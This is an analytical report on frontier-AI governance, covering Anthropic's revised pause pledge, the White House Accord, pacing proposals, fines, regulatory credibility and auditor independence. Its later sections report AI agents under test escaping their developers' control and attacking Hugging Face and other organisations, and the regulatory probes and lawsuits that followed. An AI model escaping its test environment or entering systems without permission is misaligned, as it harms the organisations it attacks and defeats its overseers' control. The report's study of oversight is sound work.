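It is easier to check whether a developer has published a safety framework than whether it has kept its other promises. That same month, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before publishing a safety report. Google had called the early release "experimental" and maintained that it was honouring its commitments. Nobody had the authority to decide whether an experimental release counts as a release, so the dispute was left unresolved.

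### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic had made the best-known promise of this kind before the Seoul summit. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required the company to have stronger safeguards ready as its models reached set levels of capability, and to pause the training of more powerful models if the safeguards fell behind. Ordinary competition did not excuse the company from this pledge, but the policy's first version made an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards catastrophe. Anthropic later added that it might lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a danger threshold without equivalent ones.

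Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Under it, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company now publishes Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out its planned safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. It also separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

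Anthropic mainly argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do research on the strongest models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Amodei has kept to this position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

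The repeated game partly supports Anthropic's position. A developer that always waits gets 0 in every round against a rival that cheats, and the rival has no reason to stop because it can take 5 each time without losing anything. A conditional promise can do better. But Anthropic's promise applies only while it has a lead, so it lapses in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is strongest.

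Chris Painter of METR told *Time* that he understood the change and welcomed the emphasis on open reporting, but worried that without a fixed threshold that forces a halt, danger could grow slowly with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Outsiders could notice when Anthropic crossed the old threshold. It is much harder for them to judge whether a lead is "significant", and Anthropic makes that judgment itself.

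The episode is also a clear case of time inconsistency. By the time a pause became realistic, Anthropic had benefited from its pledge for more than two years, and its business had grown, so stopping would cost it more. Outsiders should therefore give less weight to any pledge that a developer can rewrite alone, including the one that replaced Anthropic's original pledge.

### The White House Accord

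On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that describes four layers of control. In the first, a company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developer intends) during training and use. These controls cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking other systems. In the second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. In the third, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. In the fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the fixes.

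Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it provides for no penalties, no supervising federal agency and no government certification, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. It also doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method, Business Standard's *US AI accord* reported. Both thorough and cursory examinations could therefore count, as with the audits in Illinois.

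The wording is weak as well. Connor Martin, who used to negotiate security agreements with companies for the US government, noted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. He argued that a government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody can show that a company has violated them. In the last lines, as quoted by IANS, the signatories write somewhat more firmly that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". A company would therefore break its word if it hired no auditor, but perhaps not if it hired an undemanding one.

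The accord neither defines key terms such as "alignment" and "robust internal controls" nor provides a way to measure them. The governance expert Luiza Jarovsky criticised this gap in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. The law professor Kimberlee Weatherall objected that companies can "define what counts as safety", according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026). Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, similarly criticised the accord for letting each company set the scope and scale of its own oversight. But the signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, and three of them also plan an industry standards body, so some of these gaps may close.

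In the repeated game, the Accord does little to help rivals detect a breach sooner. An outside auditor may well find a breach early, but under the four layers the report goes to a committee of the company's own board. Unless the company publishes the report, rivals and customers learn nothing and cannot respond. Some possible rivals also stayed out of the Accord. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had been among the six highest scorers on the 2023 commitments.

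Existing law gives regulators some power to enforce the Accord. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said in WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026) that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can treat a broken public promise as deception. But the vaguer the promise, the harder it is to show that a company broke it.

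### Slowing down if the others do

The Accord does not address the pace of development, although several of its signatories had called for a slowdown two weeks earlier. The calls had begun among their staff in late July, when more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quoted one of the employees, Leo Gao of OpenAI, as saying that "we must coordinate to slow down".

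Amodei took up the phrase in his essay of 12 September. He argued that developers needed time to make their models safe and that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk, but he did not propose to halt training. Amodei set out three steps:

- Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators lasting access like that of an employee.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
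- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which would make a slowdown verifiable but would not cause one. The other two steps depend on rivals and governments.

This caution is reasonable if a developer is unsure about its rival. With the original payoffs and a δ of 0.6, waiting is worth 3/0.4 = 7.5 against a rival that keeps its word, and cheating is worth 5 + 0.6/0.4 = 6.5. Against a rival that always cheats, waiting once and then giving up is worth 1.5, while never waiting is worth 2.5. Waiting therefore gains 1 in the first case and loses 1 in the second, so the developer should wait only if it thinks its rival is at least as likely to keep its word as to cheat. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) applies the same logic to governments.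 Restraint makes sense for each government only if it is confident enough that the other is also constrained, but this confidence can come from shared warning signs and enforceable brakes instead of trust.

The replies to Amodei did little to create such confidence. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace the frontier and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI also endorsed the call, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities is a different promise from pacing the frontier, because a company can keep using a withheld model internally, including to build the next one, and rivals would find it hard to tell how far the company had got.

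Governments were less receptive. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump refused and that China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Without government help, an agreement to slow down could itself be illegal. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a promise between competitors to develop more slowly can look like an agreement to restrict output, which American antitrust law forbids, and the existing exemptions give only partial protection. Felstead (2026) had raised the problem in June in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*. Regulators have reason to be suspicious of such promises, since economists use the same repeated game to explain how companies keep prices high without a contract.

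An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, compared four ways to organise such a slowdown. In the first, a developer whose model shows dangerous capabilities pauses voluntarily, under public pressure. In the second, developers agree in advance on when to pause. In the third, they share an auditor and all agree to pause if any model fails its tests. In the fourth, the law requires developers to test their models and, if necessary, to pause. The third version comes closest to solving the problems in the game, because one auditor would apply one standard and every participant would have to respond to the result. It would also need the most care over antitrust law, because companies would be agreeing to stop when one of them fails.

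Another difficulty is that a slowdown can benefit some developers more than others. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can make the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that binds everyone equally protects whoever is ahead. This gives the companies behind Anthropic a reason to refuse or to ask for different terms, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

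By November, Amodei was relying more on legislation. He proposed principles for a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast companies may let AI systems build their own successors. He wrote that Anthropic had already taken first steps in this direction by itself. Such a law would remove much of the need for each company to guess what the others will do. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also suggested in *How to pace the US frontier* that it may be good to start with domestic regulation, before any international agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserted without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

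### What voluntary promises can still do

For now, oversight of frontier AI relies heavily on voluntary promises. Rost calls them the mechanism actually in operation for the most capable AI systems, although he considers their design the weakest of the six arrangements he compared. Companies can adopt them quickly and try different methods. According to National Law Review, if a regulator tried to prescribe every technical safeguard, its rules could soon become obsolete. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) called the White House Accord "in many ways a positive step" but noted that it left questions unanswered.

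A promise can also change the payoffs. Mehta argued that companies have a strong reason to earn trust because they want people to use their products at a time when the public is sceptical of AI. Amodei describes a similar effect in hiring, as part of what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down, and those companies then became much more interested in the practice. If such pressure lowered the reward for cheating from 5 to 4, the promise in the game would hold at a δ of 1/3 instead of 1/2. The evidence for the hiring effect comes from an executive whose company benefits from the story, but the mechanism is plausible. Such pressure works best for practices that recruits and customers can see.

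Developers sometimes hold back despite competition, even when doing so means a real sacrifice. OpenAI paused part of its training after the breach of Hugging Face, and it cancelled the release of a model over safety concerns the day before the Accord. These decisions followed evidence about its own systems, so they don't show much about whether a company would wait just to keep a promise while its own model seemed safe.

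Voluntary practice can also serve as a basis for law, as it did for California's SB 53. The signatories of the Accord wrote that it "may make sense to codify" their steps over time. But a promise may also make new law seem unnecessary. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can give the illusion of significant action while a company changes nothing. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, with evidence of what they did to meet each part. Such a report would shorten the delay in detection, which in the game is enough to lower the threshold from 0.79 to 0.5. The Accord's report would be due at the end of March 2027.

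## Can governments make penalties credible?

A company that ignores its promises under the White House Accord faces no penalty. Governments can, however, fine a company that breaks the law or keep its products off the market. A developer will take such a threat seriously if the penalty is large enough and the developer expects the government to impose it.

### When a fine is large enough

To deter a breach, the chance of punishment (q) times the penalty (F) must exceed the gain from the breach (G), as with the two developers who promised to wait. A company is punished only if somebody notices the breach, the authority decides to act on it, and the case survives in court. If each step has an 80% chance, q is only about 51%.

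Under the AI Act, the EU can fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. A hypothetical developer with a yearly turnover of $40 billion would face a maximum fine of $1.2 billion, and at a 50% chance of punishment the expected cost would be $0.6 billion. If a safety rule delayed by a month a new product expected to earn $20 billion a year, the delay would cost the developer about $1.7 billion. That is nearly three times the expected fine, so a developer that cared only about money would break the rule.

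Better detection alone would not deter the developer, since even if a $1.2 billion fine were certain, it would be less than the $1.7 billion at stake. At a 50% chance of punishment, the fine would have to exceed $3.3 billion, which is more than 8% of turnover.

This comparison is rough because it counts revenue without subtracting the cost of earning it, and because some customers who would have bought the product in the first month will buy it in the second. If the company loses only 36 cents of each delayed dollar, its gain from the breach falls to $0.6 billion, and the fine is just about large enough to offset it. But a month's lead over a rival may be worth far more than a month's sales. Fines also come late. If the company pays three years after the breach and discounts future money at 10% a year, the fine counts for a quarter less when it decides whether to commit the breach.

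Penalties proposed in the United States can be much smaller. A draft federal bill of June 2026 would have allowed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The invented product earns about $55 million a day. A developer that released it a month early would owe at most $30 million for a single continuing violation, and would need to commit about 55 violations at once for the penalties to cancel the gain.

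### Keeping a product off the market

Losing a market can cost a company more than a fine would. Rost rates the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, as strong on accountability partly because it can order recalls and withdraw permission to sell a device. The AI Act gives the European Commission a similar power to have a general-purpose model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

If the hypothetical developer earns a quarter of the new product's revenue in the EU, a six-month ban there costs it $2.5 billion, more than twice the maximum fine. With a 50% chance of receiving both penalties, its expected loss is $0.6 billion + $1.25 billion = $1.85 billion, slightly more than it gains by releasing early.

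The expected cost would exceed $1.7 billion only if the Commission imposed a ban after at least 43% of breaches. Because it punishes only half of all breaches in this example, about 85% of its punishments would have to include a ban. Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission department that set up the AI Office, suggested in 2024 that such measures would be rarer. He said the new office was built to use its powers, including sanctions and intervention in the market, but described these as extreme scenarios, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Birou pentru Inteligență Artificială inaugurat la Bruxelles*.

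There is good reason for this reluctance. A fine brings in money, while a ban also hurts the hospitals, software companies and public offices that have built the product into their work. A ban also cannot undo the breach, which has already happened by the time the government has to decide. The government may then prefer a warning or a small fine, and a developer can foresee this, just as people on the flood plain foresee that the government will build levees.

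A very harsh penalty can deter less than a moderate one if the government is less likely to carry it out. For example, a government might carry out a $2 billion penalty 80% of the time but a $10 billion penalty only 10% of the time. If every breach is detected, the expected costs to the developer are $1.6 billion and $1 billion. Doubling a penalty raises the expected cost only if the chance of carrying it out falls by less than half.

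Governments can make a harsh penalty more credible by limiting the harm it does to others. A regulator could ban only the new model and leave the old one on sale, or stop the company from taking on new customters while existing ones keep their service. It could also penalize individuals, since customers would barely notice if an executive had to pay damages. When Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June 2026, it named Sam Altman personally and asked for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *florida sues openai and sam altman over chatgpt public safety risks* (2026).

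A government that depends on an industry has another reason not to penalize it. California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the money helped turn a state deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). California still sued OpenAI, so dependence evidently does not rule out enforcement. However, the state is asking for safer testing and money, neither of which would close the company down.

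### Heavy fines and voluntary schemes

A developer cannot opt out of a law unless it leaves the market, but it can decline to join a voluntary scheme. In such a scheme, a heavier fine may deter cheating but also discourage developers from joining, because even an honest member might be fined by mistake.

A simple model shows how the two effects interact. Let V be the value of membership, for instance through customers' trust or access to government contracts, and let C be the cost of following the rules. The scheme punishes a cheating member with probability q and an honest member, wrongly, with probability e. A developer then has three options:

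- Staying outside is worth 0.
- Joining and following the rules is worth V − C − eF.
- Joining and secretly breaking them is worth V − qF.

Following the rules beats cheating when (q − e) × F is greater than C. Honest membership beats staying outside when e × F is less than V − C. The fine therefore has to lie between two limits:

C / (q − e) < F < (V − C) / e.

In the table below, following the rules costs $1.7 billion, as in the earlier example, and membership is worth $2.2 billion.

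| Chance of punishing a cheat (q) | Chance of punishing an honest member (e) | Fine must be above | Fine must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | $3.8 billion | $10 billion |
| 75% | 5% | $2.4 billion | $10 billion |
| 50% | 10% | $4.3 billion | $5 billion |
| 50% | 15% | $4.9 billion | $3.3 billion |

In the last row, any fine large enough to deter cheating would also keep honest developers from joining. Better detection does not have this drawback in this model, because q does not appear in the upper limit. When q rises from 50% to 75%, smaller fines are enough to deter cheating, and honest developers are as willing to join as before.

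That conclusion depends on several assumptions, some of them doubtful. The model treats q and e as independent, although an overseer that acts on weaker evidence will catch more cheats and also accuse more honest companies. If raising q to 75% also raised e from 5% to 12%, fines would work only between $2.7 billion and $4.2 billion, a much narrower range than before. False accusations are a realistic risk when a rule contains words such as "adequate", which honest parties interpret differently.

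The model also assumes that inspection costs members nothing. In practice, inspectors take up staff time and see trade secrets. If closer inspection cost every member $0.3 billion, the largest fine an honest developer would accept would fall from $10 billion to $4 billion.

Even accurate, free detection can reduce membership. Suppose the rules cost a second developer $2.5 billion, more than membership is worth, so it would never join and comply. With a fine of $4 billion and a 50% chance of punishment, it would join and cheat, because cheating is worth $2.2 billion before the fine and the expected fine is $2 billion, leaving a gain of $0.2 billion. At a 75% chance, cheating would lose it $0.8 billion, so it stays outside. The scheme loses a member that would not have followed the rules, and its membership list becomes a more accurate record of who complies.

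A developer may also gain by staying outside the scheme. It can gain most when all its rivals are waiting, so staying out may become more tempting as the scheme grows. Membership could equally become more valuable as it spreads, if customers start to expect it. That would create a coordination problem, because no developer would want to join until enough others had. A government can encourage developers to join by buying only from members, or it can make the rules compulsory.

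The model also holds q fixed as the fine rises. But a government that hesitates to impose a heavy fine will impose it less often, which further weakens the case for heavy fines. The useful quantity is the difference between q and e, which measures how well overseers can tell a cheating company from an honest one. Better detection helps as long as it increases that difference at a reasonable cost.

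### Governments that change their minds

A law is also a commitment that a government may later prefer not to keep. A legislature can repeal what an earlier one enacted, and a president can revoke an executive order at any time. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the federal government.

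Trump and his allies then also tried to override state laws. A budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws until the Senate removed it 99 to 1 in July 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, Republican leaders gave up on adding a similar measure to the annual defence bill, Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) reported.

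Days later Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It created a team in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and it threatened to deny states with "onerous" laws their share of about $21 billion in federal broadband money. Mondaq's *March 2026* points out that the order does not itself cancel any state law. Farmer (2026), in *Executive Order On AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations*, noted that a state can keep enforcing its law until a court blocks that particular law.

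Federal pressure can affect state legislation without a court ruling. In February 2026 the White House sent a memo calling a Utah bill on safety plans for frontier models "unfixable", according to Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump’s AI ‘framework’ order* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Republican Doug Fiefia, later withdrew it, though he plans to bring it back.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April to block a Colorado law on AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending. CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law* reported that the Justice Department joined the case the same month. By mid-May, before any court had ruled, Colorado had replaced the law with one based on notifying people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group that opposes federal override, said the new version dropped many important safety and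 testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado's legislators may have had other reasons for the change, so it is hard to say how much the lawsuit influenced them.

Federal policy has also moved in the other direction. In a legislative framework published in March 2026, the White House opposed a new AI regulator and was sceptical of detailed rules. By early May, after previews of Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears about cyberattacks, the administration was considering whether to require government clearance before the release of some frontier models. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reports that the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared the idea to the FDA's reviews. In the June order, the administration asked only for early access. A developer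 planning its next model that spring could not have known whether it would need a licence or face almost no requirements.

This uncertainty weakens every penalty. If the hypothetical developer sees a 40% chance that the law will be repealed or overridden before its case ends, the expected fine falls from $0.6 billion to $0.36 billion. The developer also has a reason to delay hiring compliance staff, since the duty may disappear.

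The European Union has kept its AI Act but delayed parts of it. The National Law Review reported that an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 moved the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Those duties concern uses such as hiring and products such as medical devices. The duties for makers of general-purpose models stayed in place, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began on schedule. Still, companies have seen that the EU will postpone a deadline it set in law.

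Dividing power among several governments makes such reversals harder. Congress rejected the moratorium, attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia pushed back against federal pressure, and states including Illinois and Connecticut passed new laws in 2026. Developers dislike having duplicate duties, but the duplication prevents any single official from canceling all of them.

Congress could weaken or strengthen this protection. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would set a federal minimum and leave stricter state laws in force. The full text had not been released by the end of that month. Democrats take control of the House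 in January.

The two sides of the preemption debate disagree about whether the certainty of a single federal rule is worth losing state rules. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reported that Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, wants one consistent standard for all 50 states. Fiefia objected to a three-year block on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI". A single federal law would be simpler to follow, but Congress could weaken it for the whole country with one vote. A federal minimum would keep state laws in place as a backup, but it would also keep the differences between states that Schruers complains about, and someone would have to decide which state laws count as stricter.

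### What the Commission has done with its powers

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act against makers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their models' attacks on other organisations. On 29 August the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set, sent to developers of advanced models, covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

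These requests are the first in a series of escalating steps. A company risks a fine if it supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. A developer can reasonably expect the Commission to take at least the early steps, because each is much less burdensome for the Commission than a ban.

In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, including whether they had affected organisations in the EU. The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the answers.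 The Commission has not yet fined either company.

A case would have to settle whether the AI Act applies at all. The Act exempts some research, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested. Some legal experts think the Act covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official answered that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggested another route, treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the courts rejected both arguments, such an incident could not be punished, so the size of the fine would not matter.

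The Commission also has to consider how Washington would react. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and formal proceedings against OpenAI could increase the tension. If he retaliated with trade measures, European exporters who have nothing to do with AI could bear part of the cost. This makes the threat of a heavy fine less credible, even from a regulator that wants to impose one.

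### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

On 30 September 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. It opened the inquiry that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The FTC is looking for unfair or deceptive practices, and ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) noted that its investigations can lead to civil penalties.

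In October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as some marketing materials, and it plans to seek testimony from top executives, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. This combination suits a deception case because investigators can compare what a company told the public with what its staff knew. Subpoenas can therefore improve detection even if no penalty follows.

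A developer could doubt, however, that the FTC would impose a severe penalty. In July the agency voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on a White House AI task force that Engadget described as more concerned with American leadership than with regulation. Keith (2026) noted in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that when the inquiry became public, the FTC did not say whether it had found any violations or what action it might take.

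### California against OpenAI

California went further than either of them. On 16 November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. He brought both claims under laws that apply to any business, so the state does not have to show that the attack was a "critical safety incident" under SB 53.

The first claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that the company missed or ignored signs of earlier escapes while assuring the public that it had strict controls and constant oversight.

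The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a community or many people. The state argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes both claims. The complaint also cites more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI told the state that agents it was testing had escaped its control. These were not necessarily separate cyberattacks.

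Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to install monitoring systems and use secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. He also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, return money or property it gained through unfair competition, and pay $2,500 for each violation.

The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 for each defendant, a negligible amount for a company of OpenAI's size. If the court instead counted each Californian whom OpenAI had misled, and there were one million of them, the penalty would be $2.5 billion. The orders may matter more than the penalties, since they would change how OpenAI tests its models regardless of the number of violations.

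OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions, and that it would keep working with the attorney general's office.

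His objection raises a real problem for deterrence. Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own disclosures, and a company that sees a rival sued after publishing its failures may publish less. Bonta answers that the full extent of the violations is unknown because OpenAI has not been transparent enough. Courts and regulators can reduce the problem by lowering penalties when a company discloses its failures promptly and raising them when it conceals them. No court has yet ruled on either of California's claims.

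## Can outside evaluators hold a developer to its word?

California's case against OpenAI rests partly on what OpenAI disclosed. Outside evaluators could give courts and regulators a second source of evidence, and good ones would make it easier to tell a cheating company from an honest one. But they mostly work inside frontier developers by invitation, so the company they are checking can influence what they see and publish.

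### How a company can influence its auditor

An auditor has a conflict of interest when an honest report could lose it something it wants. A company can replace an auditor it chose with a more lenient one the next year, or stop paying an auditor it funds. Even an evaluator that takes no money from the developer needs the developer to grant it access. Suppose the evaluator values this year's access at 1 and each later year's at 80% of the year before. Its future access is then worth 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 4. If a harsh report raises the chance that the company will permanently shut it out by 25 percentage points, publishing the report reduces the expected value of its future access by 1, the value of a full year of access now.

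Auditing can become less strict overall even if no auditor lowers its standards, because lenient auditors attract more clients. In a simple evolutionary model with invented numbers, every developer must hire an auditor, and half start with a strict one. If 10% of the developers with a strict auditor switch to a lenient one each year, only 17% of all developers still have a strict auditor after ten years (0.5 × 0.9¹⁰).

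Now suppose a regulator repeats some of the audits, and a share d of the lenient auditors' clients must move to a strict one each year because the repeat exposed their auditor. If s is the share that leaves strict auditors each year, the market settles when the two flows are equal. The share of developers with a strict auditor is then

x = d / (d + s).

If 10% of strict auditors' clients switch to lenient auditors each year (s = 10%), and repeat audits move 5% of the lenient auditors' clients the other way, a third of developers end up with strict auditors. If repeat audits move 30% instead, three quarters do.

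The mix of auditors also determines how strongly a clean report indicates safety. Suppose half of all developers are safe, strict auditors pass only the safe ones, and lenient auditors pass everybody. If a share x of developers have strict auditors, and safe and unsafe developers are equally likely to have one, a developer with a clean report is safe with probability 1/(2 − x). That is 60% when a third of developers have strict auditors and 80% when three quarters do. In practice, unsafe developers have more reason to switch to lenient auditors, which would make a clean report weaker evidence of safety.

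### The Gujarat trial

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested whether different rules make auditors more honest. Industrial plants there that could pollute heavily had to hire and pay a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied 473 of these plants for two years. They randomly placed 233 under new rules and left the other 240 under the usual ones.

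Under the new rules, plants no longer chose their auditors. The researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians later repeated the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (small particles in smoke), although independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement was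 not simply due to the researchers choosing more honest auditors.

Because the researchers introduced most of the changes together, the trial cannot fully separate the effect of random assignment from that of the central pool or the repeated measurements. It is also unclear how well the result applies to frontier AI. A second technician can check a chimney reading by measuring again, but two honest teams that evaluate the same model may disagree about how dangerous it is. Gujarat's regulator could also order a plant to close, so the plants had good reason to care about what a truthful report would show. No regulator currently has similar power to act on METR's reports.

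### What "employee-like access" means

In an essay of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic. The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and the finished models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge, in which Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman also used the words "employee-like access" when he promised to match the pledge.

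The phrase leaves open which employee it means, since a receptionist and a head of security have access to very different things. Six days after the pledges, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations proposed an answer in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for the access that a company gives its senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, except to sensitive data about customers and other outsiders. The letter has five conditions:

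- **Independence.** No frontier developer owns or governs the evaluator or has other significant business with it, and no payment depends on the findings.
- **Several viewpoints.** Each company embeds more than one organisation and lets them explain where they disagree.
- **Openness.** Evaluators can speak directly to the board and publish their findings, evidence and terms. The company may redact only for a limited time and to protect a short list of interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
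- **Protection from retaliation.** An unflattering finding must not lead to a lawsuit or to the loss of the evaluator's funding.
- **Access.** Besides systems and data, evaluators get candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff.

Signatories included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Several others worked for METR, Transluce or SecureBio, organizations that would benefit if developers embedded more evaluators, although everyone signed in a personal capacity. The letter is much more precise than the pledges, but it does not ask for the central feature of the Gujarat trial, because developers would still choose their own evaluators.

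### Anthropic's terms with METR

Anthropic was the first to turn its pledge into an arrangement with evaluators. According to *An update on independent evaluators*, which it published on 15 October 2026, the company had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. It reasoned that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, but that evaluators could study that material and publish their conclusions.

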